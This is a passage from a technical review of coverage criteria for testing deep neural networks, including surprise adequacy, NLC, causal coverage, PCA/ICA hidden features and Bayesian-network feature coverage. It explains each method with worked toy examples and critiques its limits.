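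The paths seem to determine the network's decision. When Xie and colleagues blanked out the neurons along them, the network changed its answer in 98.9% of cases on average. This also supports the claim that behaviour depends on groups of neurons, although under almost any theory we would expect blanking out the most influential neurons to do a lot of damage. The method gives less precise test targets than a list of states does. A tester can use it to look for an input that the network classifies as a dog and whose path is unusually far from the typical dog path, but many different paths are equally far away.

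### Surprise adequacy

Another way to avoid the long list is to treat all the activations as one point and measure how far it lies from the training data. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that a good test should be surprising to the network but not overly so. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes two ways of measuring surprise:

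- **By likelihood.** A density estimate built from the training activations shows how likely the network is to have seen similar activations before. The less likely they are, the higher the surprise.
- **By distance.** The tool compares the new activations with those of the training examples, for instance by straight-line distance.

To turn surprise into a coverage score, the tester sets an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The number of buckets doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

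Suppose the training data produced only the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), and surprise is the distance to the nearest of them. The tests in suite A have surprise 0, and those in suite B have surprise 1. Surprise adequacy therefore distinguishes the two suites, which no neuron-by-neuron score could do. However, (0, 1) and (1, 0) fall into the same bucket, so once a suite contains one of them, adding the other doesn't increase coverage, even if the network fails only on the other. A test generator can use an empty bucket to choose how far a new test should be from the training activations, but not in which direction.

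Kim's main result was that choosing inputs by their surprise and retraining on them improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This measures how useful the inputs are for training, not whether a high score means thorough testing.

Yuan and colleagues found discouraging results on that second question. They took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and made 10,000 near-copies by adding faint noise. With the finest buckets they tried, the near-copies filled 423 new buckets of the likelihood measure in one network, while the 10,000 real test images filled only 196. The criterion therefore scored unfamiliar noise higher than a variety of real pictures. The distance-based version was also slow, because it compares every test with all the training examples. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs, assessing one suite took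 more than 12 hours.

### Covariance within a layer

Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) as an alternative. It has no thresholds or buckets, and works directly from the covariances between activations. For neurons i and j, the covariance is

cov(i, j) = E[(nᵢ − E[nᵢ]) · (nⱼ − E[nⱼ])]

where nᵢ and nⱼ are their activations and E is the average over the test suite. It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. For i = j, it is the variance of the neuron. The score adds up the absolute values in every layer:

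NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, the outer sum runs over all layers, and the inner sums over all pairs of neurons in each layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs a table of a million covariances, about half as many entries as the list of pairwise states. Computers can update this table quickly. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, NLC took 4.4 seconds and distance-based surprise coverage took 432.5 seconds.

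The main claim for NLC is that it responds to the variety of tests rather than their number. Yuan and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 test set with two sets of noisy near-copies made from 100 of its images, one the same size as the test set and the other ten times as large. They assumed that the real test set was the most diverse and the smaller set of copies the least. In the ResNet50 network, neuron coverage gained 2.15 percentage points over the training data from the real images, 2.52 from the smaller set of copies and 4.54 from the larger one. The NLC gains were 1.03, 0.05 and 0.47, which match the assumed order of diversity.

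A test with an image generator is more convincing because it doesn't involve noise. A sample of 3,200 inputs covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes raised NLC by 653.6, while 16,000 inputs covering only five classes raised it by 280.7. Most of the other criteria increased more with the larger sample.

Yuan and colleagues also examined whether NLC responds to faults, which they defined here as misclassified adversarial examples. In ResNet50, the ordinary test set raised the NLC score by 1.0, and adversarial versions of the training images raised it by 2.4 or 22.9, depending on the method of attack. Boundary coverage rose too, so they ran a control with 1,000 images that had adversarial noise but did not change the network's answers. With one kind of noise, these harmless images still scored higher on boundary coverage than the full test set of 10,000. They scored lower than the test set on NLC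 with both kinds of noise and in all three networks.

Finally, they used each criterion to steer a fuzzer that changed the brightness, position, sharpness or style of images. A fault was now any altered image that ResNet50 misclassified. With NLC, 8,716 of 10,000 generated CIFAR-10 images were faults, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random changes and 1,063 of 1,817 for neuron coverage. These numbers probably overstate how well the method works, because the validity check accepted any image in which no pixel had changed by more than 40% of the full brightness range, and some of those images could be hard for a person to label. The random baseline skipped the check.

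The two-neuron example shows a more basic limit. Each neuron has a variance of 0.25 in both suites. The covariance is 0.25 in suite A and −0.25 in suite B, but taking the absolute value removes this difference. The table gives the scores for each suite and for all four tests together.

| Criterion | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-section coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
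| Pairwise dense coverage | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| NLC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

NLC gives suites A and B the same score and the combined suite half that score, although only the combined suite covers every case. The combined suite scores lower because a and b vary independently in it, so their covariance is zero. Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it increases, so a tool that started with suite A would discard both tests in suite B.

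NLC also doesn't produce a list of units that the suite has missed. A covariance near zero may mean that the suite has barely exercised two neurons, or that it has exercised them in every combination. The score also has no maximum. The same CIFAR-10 test set raised it by 1.03 in ResNet50 and by 403.95 in VGG16, and neither figure shows how much remains untested. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. That may be enough for a fuzzer, but it doesn't show a tester what is missing.

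### Causal links between layers

Covariance shows that two neurons vary together, but not whether one affects the other. Ji, Ma and colleagues, in *CC*, made such effects the units of coverage. Their causality-aware coverage treats the network as a graph with an arrow from each neuron to every neuron in the next layer that receives its output. The score is the share of arrows whose effect can be detected from the activations that the suite produced:

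CC = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

where E is the set of arrows in the network and Ê is the set that the tool infers from the tests.

Neurons in the same layer often rise together, so x may seem to drive y when one of x's neighbours is driving it. To check an arrow from x to y, the tool described by Ren and colleagues first measures how strongly each neighbour of x varies with x, as a share of the total for all the neighbours. It then shrinks each neighbour's activation by that share, recomputes y from x and the shrunken activations, and tests statistically whether x and the new y are independent. If they aren't, the suite has covered the arrow.

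This gives an actual list of units, and its size is manageable. There are at most as many arrows as pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and earlier work found that analysing three layers was enough. Ji and colleagues report that the criterion outperformed previous ones, with moderate overhead, on ordinary, adversarial and backdoored inputs (the last contain a hidden trigger that someone has trained the network to respond to). Ren and colleagues later tested this criterion and NLC on language models and got more mixed results.

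The two-neuron example has four arrows, from a and b to s and r. We assume each suite contains many inputs with the listed activations, so that the statistical test has enough data. For an arrow from a, the only neighbour is b, which accounts for the total in both suites, so the tool shrinks b's activation to zero. The recomputed s is then ReLU(a), which depends on a, and the recomputed r is ReLU(a − 1), which is always zero. The arrows from b behave the same way. Both suites therefore cover the two arrows to s and miss the two to r, so both score 50%.

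Suite A contains an input that turns r on and suite B doesn't, but both suites get the same score. An uncovered arrow shows the tester which connection to work on, which NLC and surprise adequacy can't do. But the tester still has to work out what situation to test, because the arrow from a to r doesn't show that b must also be on for a to have any effect. Once the tool has detected an effect, it also doesn't check whether the effect is the same at other activations.

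Of these methods, only the pairwise list can require "a on, b off", but it becomes unmanageable for larger combinations. Combining the neurons into a few hidden features before counting can shorten the list. If three features summarised a layer of 1,000 neurons, and each had five intervals, there would be 15 intervals to cover and only 125 joint combinations, each of which could serve as a test target. This only works if the features keep the differences that matter, because the coverage measure can't distinguish combinations of neurons that fall in the same feature intervals.

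## What a hidden feature is and how it is extracted

The case for covering hidden features instead of neurons starts from a claim by Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*. They argue that neurons are the smallest units of a network's syntax, while features are its smallest units of meaning. They call this a key hypothesis of deep learning and build on it without testing it. Their view that neurons have no clear meaning of their own is probably too strong, since Bau and colleagues found many single units that matched a concept. The claim about features is harder to judge, because people use the word for at least three things:

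- a property of the input, such as water on the road in a camera image
- a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of them that rises or falls with something in the input
- a concept that a person can name, such as "wet road"

In coverage testing, a hidden feature is a quantity computed from a network's activations, such as a direction in activation space. It may not track a real property of the input or match a concept with a name, and this has to be established separately for each feature. A network may have no direction for wet roads because it never learned to recognise them. It may have a direction for a property that nobody has named, such as a faint texture that separates two classes. A person may also name a direction after looking at a few images and get it wrong.

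### Directions of greatest variance

Berthier and colleagues use two standard statistical methods to find such quantities, and apply them to the neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU function. Principal component analysis (PCA) works as follows:

1. Run a sample of training inputs through the network and record every weighted sum in the chosen layer.
2. Subtract each neuron's average.
3. Find the direction along which the recorded points vary most.
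4. Find the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
5. Keep the first few directions. The position of a new input along each of them is the value of that feature.

The first direction is the unit vector d that maximises dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose weighted sums, a and b, depend on two conditions. Let w be 1 if the road is wet and −1 if it is dry, and let n be 1 at night and −1 by day:

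- a = 2w + n
- b = w + 2n

If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The variance is greatest along the direction (1, 1), where it is 9, and only 1 along (1, −1). PCA therefore returns the features

p₁ = (a + b)/√2 and p₂ = (a − b)/√2

The first feature, p₁, accounts for 90% of the total variance. It is proportional to w + n, so it shows how many of the two conditions are present and doesn't correspond to "wet road" or "night" alone. The second, p₂, is proportional to w − n and shows which condition is present when there is only one.

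### Independent directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require features to be at right angles. It looks for features that are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. A common procedure is to centre the data as before, rescale it until the variance is 1 in every direction, and then rotate the axes. Since every rotation now has the same variance along each axis, the algorithm looks for the axes along which the values are least like a bell curve. This works because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves are.

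In the example, p₁ and p₂ are uncorrelated but not independent. If p₁ is at either extreme, p₂ must be zero. ICA recovers the two original conditions:

i₁ = (2a − b)/3 = w and i₂ = (2b − a)/3 = n

| Condition | a, b | p₁, p₂ | i₁, i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet night | 3, 3 | 4.24, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Wet day | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, −1 |
| Dry night | −1, 1 | 0, −1.41 | −1, 1 |
| Dry day | −3, −3 | −4.24, 0 | −1, −1 |

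The choice between PCA and ICA affects which combinations of feature values a tester would count as untested. The two PCA features take three values each, which makes nine combinations, but only four can occur, so a test generator would waste effort on the other five. The ICA features have four combinations, and all of them occur.

ICA does better than PCA here because the example suits it. It can't separate the original quantities if more than one of them follows a bell curve, and it may not recover them if the training images show rain mostly at night, because wetness and darkness are then not independent. The order and sign of its features are also arbitrary, whereas PCA at least ranks features by variance. Standard PCA and ICA can't return more features than the layer has neurons, so a layer in superposition, such as the one that stored five features in two dimensions, requires another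 method, for example a sparse autoencoder.

Berthier and colleagues compared PCA and ICA in 360 test-generation runs on a small digit classifier. The choice made no visible difference to the coverage reached or the number of tests generated. The two methods could still point a tester to different gaps, even if their features are equally easy to cover.

### Selecting the important neurons

A more conservative approach keeps single neurons but covers only those that matter most to the network's decisions. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, call their version DeepImportance. It divides a class score among the neurons layer by layer, as Xie and colleagues also do to find critical decision paths, and calls each neuron's share its relevance:

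Rⱼ = Σₖ (hⱼ · wⱼₖ / Σᵢ hᵢ · wᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of k. The formula omits a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

In the small network with three hidden neurons, the input (0.1, −0.1) produces activations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The winning score is B = 3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.1, so h₁ has a relevance of 0.9 and h₂ has 1.2. Although h₂ has a lower activation than h₁, it contributed more to the answer, which neuron coverage can't show.

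DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training set and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals in a layer. It then groups each kept neuron's activations into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that separates the values best. The units to cover are the combinations of clusters, one from each kept neuron. Keeping all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations. With m = 6, the networks in the experiments had between 64 and 486.

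This shortens the list, but each unit is still built from single neurons, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars remains ambiguous. Gerasimou and colleagues assume that the clusters correspond to different features of the input, but they didn't check this assumption with human judges.

To check whether the selected neurons were important, they altered the most relevant pixels of each image. The activations of the selected neurons in LeNet-5 changed by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for randomly chosen neurons. However, both the pixels and the neurons were chosen with the same relevance method, so a strong link between them is unsurprising.

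### Rules for human-labelled attributes

Feature-guided analysis works the other way round. A person first names an attribute, such as "shadow on the runway", and labels a set of images by whether they have it. The method records the activations for each image and trains a decision tree on them, which sorts the images through a series of questions about single neurons. If all the training images that reach the same leaf have the attribute, the questions and answers leading there become a rule.

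*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example with 7,203 test images, of which 4,000 have the attribute. One rule applies when neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94. This holds for 2,931 images, of which 2,900 have the attribute, so the rule has a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. A second rule from the same tree finds the other 1,100 images with the attribute, with a precision of 83.3%. No image can satisfy both rules, so their recalls add up, and together they find all 4,000 images with a precision of 94.1%.

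Combining the ten rules with the highest recall into an ensemble increased test recall by 25.76% on handwritten digits and 30.81% on images of lymphoma tissue, and reduced precision by less than 1%.

An earlier replication by some of the same researchers, *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025), tested single rules on handwritten digits and found an average precision of 99.6% and recall of 60.3%. The precision is less impressive than it looks because the attributes were single digits or groups of digits, so the rules mostly predict what the network was trained to output. For six of the ten digits, the best rule begins with a threshold on what appears to be the network's own score for that digit.

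The original experiments, whose results Formica and colleagues reprint, are a harder test because they include attributes that the network doesn't output, such as shadows on a runway or whether a vehicle is parked. Average precision was 77% and recall was 62% for a runway network, compared with 74% and 32% for a detector of objects in road scenes.

A network may have learned a concept even if the rule for it has low recall. The rule for digits with a straight line (1, 4 and 7) had a recall of 29% in one digit classifier and 90% in another. The concept may be spread over more leaves in the first classifier's tree, and the gains from ensembles fit this explanation.

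### Latent variables of a generative model

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on the data separately from the network under test. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns them back into an image. The pair is trained to reproduce the original image and to keep the distributions of the latent variables close to independent normal distributions.

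*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) uses eight latent variables for handwritten digits and divides each into three equally likely ranges, which gives 6,561 combinations. Images of any one digit covered between 14% and 30% of these, while all ten digits together covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73.4% in every case, so it couldn't distinguish a test suite with only sevens from one with all ten digits. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa) also measures coverage in latent space.

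A latent variable might track something recognizable, like the thickness of a pen stroke, but Byun and Rayadurgam note that they can't control which feature it learns. More importantly for testing, latent variables describe the data, not the network. If one classifier ignores stroke thickness and another depends on it, the same tests get the same score for both. The score is useful for comparing test suites, but it doesn't measure what either classifier has learned.

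### How the methods compare

| Method | Needs labels? | Can a person read the result? | Linear? | Can a wanted value be turned back into an input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | Often not | Yes | Yes, by solving or searching for an input |
| ICA | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, in the same way |
| DeepImportance | No attribute labels | Only if the single neurons are readable | Each neuron's value is, but the choice of neurons and clusters isn't | In principle, since each cluster is a range of activations |
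| Feature-guided analysis | Yes, for every attribute | The attribute has a name, but rules can be long | No, though each condition in a rule is | In principle, by searching for an input that meets the conditions |
| Latent variables | No, or class labels in some versions | Sometimes | No | Yes, directly through the decoder |

Only feature-guided analysis guarantees that each feature it finds has a name, but it can find only attributes that somebody thought to label. Methods that don't need labels can find a gap in the tests that nobody had thought of, though a tester may be unable to say what the gap is.

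Linearity mostly matters for generating tests. If a feature is a weighted sum, requiring its value to be between 2 and 3 gives two linear inequalities, which a solver can combine with its equations for the earlier layers. Berthier and colleagues restricted themselves to linear methods for this reason, not because they had shown that networks store features along straight lines.

### Features that extraction can miss

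PCA can miss a rare feature. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a person lying in the road, and this moves the activations by 5 units along some direction. The variance along that direction is 0.001 × 0.999 × 25, or about 0.025. An ordinary difference in brightness that moves the activations one unit either way has a variance of 1, which is 40 times larger, so PCA ranks brightness higher and will probably drop the direction for the person. ICA has a better chance of finding it, because a value that is nearly always the same and occasionally very different is far from normally distributed. But many people run PCA before ICA to reduce the number of dimensions, and that step will probably remove the feature.

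DeepImportance has a similar weakness because it sums relevance over many inputs. Over the small network's four tests, the total relevance for the winning answers is 3.4 for h₁, 1.2 for h₂ and 5.6 for h₃. With m = 2, the method drops h₂, although h₂ supplied more than half of the winning score on the only test that activated it.

Labels help only if there are enough examples. In the runway experiments, the rule for the absence of skid marks was based on five training images, and its precision on new images was 0%. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) choose unlikely latent values in generative models to produce rare inputs. This can produce rare versions of what the model has learned, but not a feature it never learned.

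**A feature absent from the extraction data.** Suppose the tester in the wet-road example uses only daytime images. The recorded points are then (−3, −3) for a dry road and (1, −1) for a wet one. PCA finds a single direction, (2, 1), with dry roads at −2.24 and wet ones at 2.24. A dry road at night gives (−1, 1), which lands between them at 1.34. The coverage tool therefore records it as a fairly wet road and records nothing about the darkness.

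The tester could catch this by also measuring how far each input lies from the extracted directions. The night image is 2.68 units from the line, while both daytime points lie on it.

Latent variables are also limited by the data they are learned from. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that *Input Distribution Coverage* can only score inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data. Feature-guided analysis needs examples to learn a rule too, but the gap is easy to see when an attribute such as "night" is listed with no images.

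On the two-neuron layer, PCA and ICA return different pairs of features, and both pairs reproduce the activations exactly, so comparing their fit can't show which pair the network "really" has. Examining the later layers might, because they determine what the network does with the activations.

### Testing whether the network uses a feature

Suppose the next layer gives a slippery-road warning if 2a − b is above zero, which happens exactly when the road is wet. Suppose also that most wet roads in the test images appear at night. Darkness then correlates with the warning, and a rule that predicts warnings from n would be fairly accurate, even though the network doesn't use n to compute the warning.

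To find out, the tester has to intervene by changing the value of one feature inside the network, holding the others fixed, and running the remaining layers. A dry road by day gives (a, b) = (−3, −3). To raise n from −1 to 1, the tester adds (2, 4), which gives (−1, 1). The value of 2a − b is still −3, so there is no warning. To raise w from −1 to 1 while keeping n at −1, the tester adds (4, 2) to the original pair, which gives (1, −1). This raises 2a − b to 3, and the warning comes on.

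The direction that measures a feature can differ from the direction that changes only that feature. The formula (2a − b)/3 measures w, but moving the activations along (2, −1) would raise w and also lower n. With PCA, the two directions are the same because its features are at right angles.

Moving p₁ from its lowest to its highest value also triggers the warning, because p₁ includes wetness. An intervention can therefore show that a feature matters without showing that it is the smallest unit of meaning. Here p₁ can be split into two parts, only one of which affects the warning.

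Radford and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on their sentiment unit. When they fixed its value as positive or negative, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment. This is much stronger evidence that the unit represents sentiment than its accuracy as a classifier, because it shows that changing the unit changes the output as expected.

A fair test of a feature's role compares changing the feature with making an equally large change in a random direction, and it uses feature values that real inputs produce. Any large disturbance can break a network, so a changed answer is not enough to establish the feature's role. Blanking out a critical decision path, for example, doesn't reveal what the neurons on it represent. If the answer stays the same, the feature may still matter, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere in the layer.

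None of the extraction methods above includes such a test. Feature-guided rules are judged by how well they predict a label, and Gerasimou and colleagues altered pixels, which can change many features at once. Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues come closer in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*. They give PCA and ICA features importance weights by disturbing one feature at a time and measuring how much a probability distribution shifts. But the distribution comes from a separate statistical model fitted to the feature values, so a large weight shows that the feature matters in that model, not necessarily in the network. If the statistical model has picked up a mere correlation, such as the one between night and the warning, the weight will reflect that too.

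## Measuring feature coverage with a Bayesian network

Berthier and colleagues divide the values of each extracted feature into intervals and use a Bayesian network to record how often tests fall into each interval. A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each quantity of interest, arrows showing which quantities depend on which, and a table of probabilities at every node. Here it summarizes the feature values that a set of inputs produced.

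Building it takes four steps:

1. Choose some layers, run the training inputs through the neural network, and use component analysis to reduce each layer's weighted sums to a few features.
2. Cut each feature's values into intervals, so that every input falls into exactly one interval per feature.
3. Make each feature a node, and draw an arrow to it from every feature in the previous chosen layer.
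4. Run the test suite through the neural network, note the intervals that each test falls into, and estimate the probability tables from these counts.

The features and intervals come from the training data, and the test suite determines only the probabilities. A tester can therefore compare two suites using the same features and intervals.

### Choosing the intervals

Berthier and colleagues tried three ways of dividing a feature's values into intervals. Equal-width intervals divide the range between the lowest and highest training values into k equal parts. Equal-count intervals put about the same number of training inputs in each part. The density method estimates a smooth curve showing how common each value is, then places boundaries where the curve crosses a minimum height and at pronounced dips above that height.

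With the equal-width and equal-count methods, a tester can add two outer intervals, one below the lowest training value and one above the highest. These intervals are the feature equivalent of the corner-case regions that Ma and colleagues defined for neurons, and a test that reaches one may be just as unrealistic.

The choice of method can change the score a lot. Suppose 900 training inputs have feature values spread evenly between 0 and 2, and another 100 have values between 8 and 10. A suite of 200 tests has the same proportions.

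| Method | Intervals, including the outer ones | Intervals the suite reaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, k = 5 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Equal count, k = 5 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Density | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The equal-count method gives the highest score but hides a gap. Its last ordinary interval runs from about 1.78 to 10, so it includes both common values just below 2 and the separate group between 8 and 10. If the tester removed every test in that group, the equal-count score would still be 71%, while the equal-width score would fall to 14% and the density score to 20%.

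### Feature coverage

Feature coverage is the average, over all features, of the share of intervals that the suite exercises often enough:

FC(T) = (1/|V|) Σ (intervals of f with P ≥ ε) / (all intervals of f)

The sum runs over every feature f in the set V. P is the share of tests in the suite T that fall into an interval, and ε is the smallest share that counts as enough.

Suppose a suite has 200 tests, ε is 0.01, and there are two features:

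| Feature | Tests in each interval | Share of tests | Intervals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100, 90, 10, 0 | 50%, 45%, 5%, 0% | 3 of 4 |
| f₂ | 120, 79, 1 | 60%, 39.5%, 0.5% | 2 of 3 |

Feature coverage is (3/4 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.71. The last interval of f₂ doesn't count, although one test reached it.

The empty interval of f₁ also needs more than one test. If the tester adds m tests that fall into it, its share becomes m/(200 + m). This is 0.5% for one test, 0.99% for two and 1.48% for three, so covering it takes three. The number grows with the size of the suite, from one test in a suite of 100 or fewer to 100 tests in a suite of 10,000.

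Adding ordinary tests can lower the score. The third interval of f₁ has 10 tests, which is 5% of the suite. If the tester adds 801 tests that all fall into the two largest intervals of each feature, the third interval's share drops to 10/1,001, just under 1%. It no longer counts as covered, and feature coverage falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Deleting tests can also raise the score. If the tester removes 100 ordinary tests from the original suite, the single test in the last interval of f₂ becomes 1% of the suite, and coverage rises to 0.875.

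Setting a minimum share of tests per interval violates Kim and colleagues' requirement that adding tests must never lower a coverage score. Setting a minimum number of tests would avoid the problem. A minimum share makes sense if the aim is a balanced suite, but the score then reflects the mix of tests as well as what they have exercised.

Berthier and colleagues call feature coverage the counterpart of neuron coverage, and it misses combinations for the same reason.

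### Feature-dependence coverage

Berthier and colleagues handle combinations with the tables in the later layers. Each table has one entry for every pairing of an interval of its feature with a combination of intervals in the previous chosen layer. The entry is a conditional probability, the share of the tests producing that combination that also fell into that interval.

For one feature f, dependence coverage is

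(entries with P(k | c) ≥ ε or P(k) < ε) / (all entries)

where k is an interval of f and c is a combination of intervals in the previous layer. The score for the suite is the average over all features that have a previous layer. In an example by Berthier and colleagues, a suite has full feature coverage but leaves two of 32 table entries at zero, so its dependence coverage is 30/32, or 94%.

The condition P(k) < ε exempts every entry for an interval that the suite hardly reaches. Feature coverage already penalises that gap, and the exemption prevents dependence coverage from penalising it again. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score.

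The two-neuron layer from earlier shows an odd effect of the exemption. Here a and b are features with two intervals each, low and high. The next layer has one feature, u, which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is high and 0 otherwise. Suite A contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and suite B contains (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Suite | Feature coverage | Dependence coverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 75% | 62.5% |
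| B | 83% | 75% | 62.5% |
| A and B together | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The table for u has eight entries. Suite A fills two, and the four entries for u = 1 are exempt because the suite never produces u = 1, so six of the eight count as covered. Adding suite B fills two more entries but ends the exemption, so the count falls to four. The combined suite gets the lowest product even though it exercises everything this layer can do.

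No further test can raise that score, because the same values of a and b always give the same u, which makes the four remaining entries impossible. Trained classifiers have the same problem, since they normally compute the same result from the same activations. If the extracted features kept all the information that the next layer uses, each combination could lead to only one interval of each later feature. Dependence coverage could then never exceed 20% if each feature had five intervals and the tests exercised all of them. Higher scores are possible only because the features and intervals discard information, so inputs that look identical in one layer end up in different intervals in the next. A score near 100% may therefore reflect crude features and intervals as much as a thorough test suite.

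The separate scores still have some value as a list of gaps. In the example, they show that suite A lacks u = 1 and suite B lacks u = 0, which a tester can act on. (A neuron in the next layer that computed u would reveal the same gap.)

### How the tool treats combinations that no test produced

These scores assume that the probabilities come only from counting tests. Software that estimates probabilities often adds a small number, called a pseudocount, to every count. As artint.info's *10.1 Probabilistic Learning* explains, this prevents an event that is possible but absent from the data from getting a probability of zero. Adding pseudocounts would be a mistake when measuring coverage, because the tester is looking for the zeros. With a pseudocount of 1 and a suite of 50 tests, an empty interval in a feature with four intervals would get a probability of 1/54, or 1.9%, and pass the 1% threshold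 even though no test covered it.

DeepConcolic, which implements these criteria, uses version 0.14 of the software library pomegranate. According to pomegranate's *Bayesian Networks*, the library can fit a network quickly by summing counts through the data. The documentation for the current version, which is a rewrite of the one DeepConcolic uses, gives a default pseudocount of zero for this kind of table. This suggests that DeepConcolic doesn't smooth the counts for individual features, but version 0.14 may have a different default.

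The dependence tables look more troubling. The tutorial by Berthier and colleagues shows a run on a clothing-image classifier with three layers, three features per layer and five intervals per feature. That makes 45 intervals and, in the last two layers, six tables of 625 entries each, for a total of 3,750. After 100 tests, the tool reported 81.397% coverage. This equals 39/45 × 3,522/3,750, so it is evidently the product of the two scores, and dependence coverage was 93.9%.

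But 100 tests can't exercise that many combinations. Each test fills at most one entry in each of the six tables, for a total of at most 600, and the six uncovered intervals can exempt at most 750 more. That accounts for at most 1,350 of the 3,750 entries, or 36%, so the tool must have counted at least 2,172 others as covered without any test. After two more tests, the run ended with a reported score of 86.667%, or 39/45 × 1, which would mean that 102 tests had achieved full dependence coverage.

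The most likely explanation is that when no test has produced a combination, the tool gives each of the five intervals that could follow it a probability of 20%, far above any sensible threshold. Adding a pseudocount to every entry could have a similar effect. Either way, the dependence score in this run doesn't measure the share of combinations that the tests exercised.

The same default could affect feature coverage in the later layers if the tool derives those probabilities from the tables. The Bayesian network has no arrows between features in the first chosen layer, so it treats them as independent. For suite A, it would give each of the four combinations of a and b a probability of 25%, although the suite contains only two of them. With an equal split for the two missing combinations, u = 1 would get a probability of 25% and count as covered, even though no test produced it.

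### The size of the tables

If every feature has five intervals, the table for a feature that depends on three features in the previous layer has 5 × 5³ = 625 entries. With ten features in that layer, the table has 5¹¹ entries, or about 49 million. Each test fills only one entry per table, so no realistic suite could exercise more than a tiny part of it. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and recommend keeping the numbers of features and intervals small.

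Using only a few features per layer can miss most of the variance. In the clothing classifier, three features per layer captured 16.6% of the variance in the first chosen layer, 18.6% in the second and 46.7% in the third. Berthier and colleagues argue that even a small share is enough for generating new tests. It is a more serious limitation for scoring a test suite, because the features leave out more than four-fifths of the first layer's variance, and inputs can differ there without changing the score. In a network that recognises human activities from smartphone sensors, three features captured between 61% and 76% of the variance in each layer. Because the amount left out depends heavily on the network, testers should report the captured variance next to the coverage score.

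### What the arrows record

Berthier and colleagues describe the arrows between layers as causal relationships. The arrows point in the right direction, since earlier layers determine later ones. But the tables contain only conditional frequencies, and nobody has changed one feature and measured the effect on the next.

The slippery-road warning from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the suite has 100 night images, 80 of them with wet roads, and 100 daytime images, 20 of them with wet roads. If the extraction kept darkness but missed wetness, the table would show a warning for 80% of night images and 20% of daytime ones. Darkness would look important, although the network doesn't use it for the warning. If the suite had equal numbers of wet roads by day and by night, the same network would not produce this pattern.

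If the extraction had kept both features, the table would list the warning for each combination of the two, and the tester could see that only wetness matters. So the arrows can be a reasonable guide when all the important features are present and the suite includes them in varied combinations, but the tester usually doesn't know whether either condition holds.

### Weighting features by importance

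In ordinary feature coverage every feature counts equally. Alshareef and colleagues object that a suite with 87% coverage may have missed the most important features. They replace the equal weights with importance weights that add up to 1:

WFC(T) = Σ w(f) · (intervals of f with P ≥ ε) / (all intervals of f)

In the example with 200 tests, weights of 0.9 for f₁ and 0.1 for f₂ give 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.74 instead of 0.71. Swapping the weights gives 0.675. Whatever the weights, the score stays between 0.67 and 0.75, the coverage of the two features.

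The weights come from a method by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*. They fit the Bayesian network to training data and compute the probability it gives to each input's combination of intervals. Then they take one feature and move every input to a neighbouring interval of that feature, choosing at random if there are two. They recompute the probabilities and measure the distance between the old and new lists. A larger distance gives the feature a larger weight.

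The feature weights depend a good deal on the distance measure and on how the distances are converted into weights. In the earlier paper's example with six features, one of its ten distance measures gives values from 0.142 to 0.448. The paper's method raises e to the power of each distance and then divides each result by the total, which gives fairly even weights between 0.14 and 0.19. The 2023 paper divides the distances directly by their total, which would give weights between 0.08 and 0.25 on the same numbers. With another distance measure, the sum of absolute differences, a different feature ranks first.

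A feature can also get a large weight because of how the tester divided its values into intervals. Suppose a feature in the first chosen layer has no influence on any other feature. If 98% of inputs fall into its middle interval and 1% into each neighbour, moving an input out of the middle makes its combination of intervals 98 times less likely, so the feature gets a positive weight under the sum of absolute differences. If the feature instead has two intervals that each hold half the inputs, moving an input from one to the other leaves the probability unchanged, and the weight is zero.

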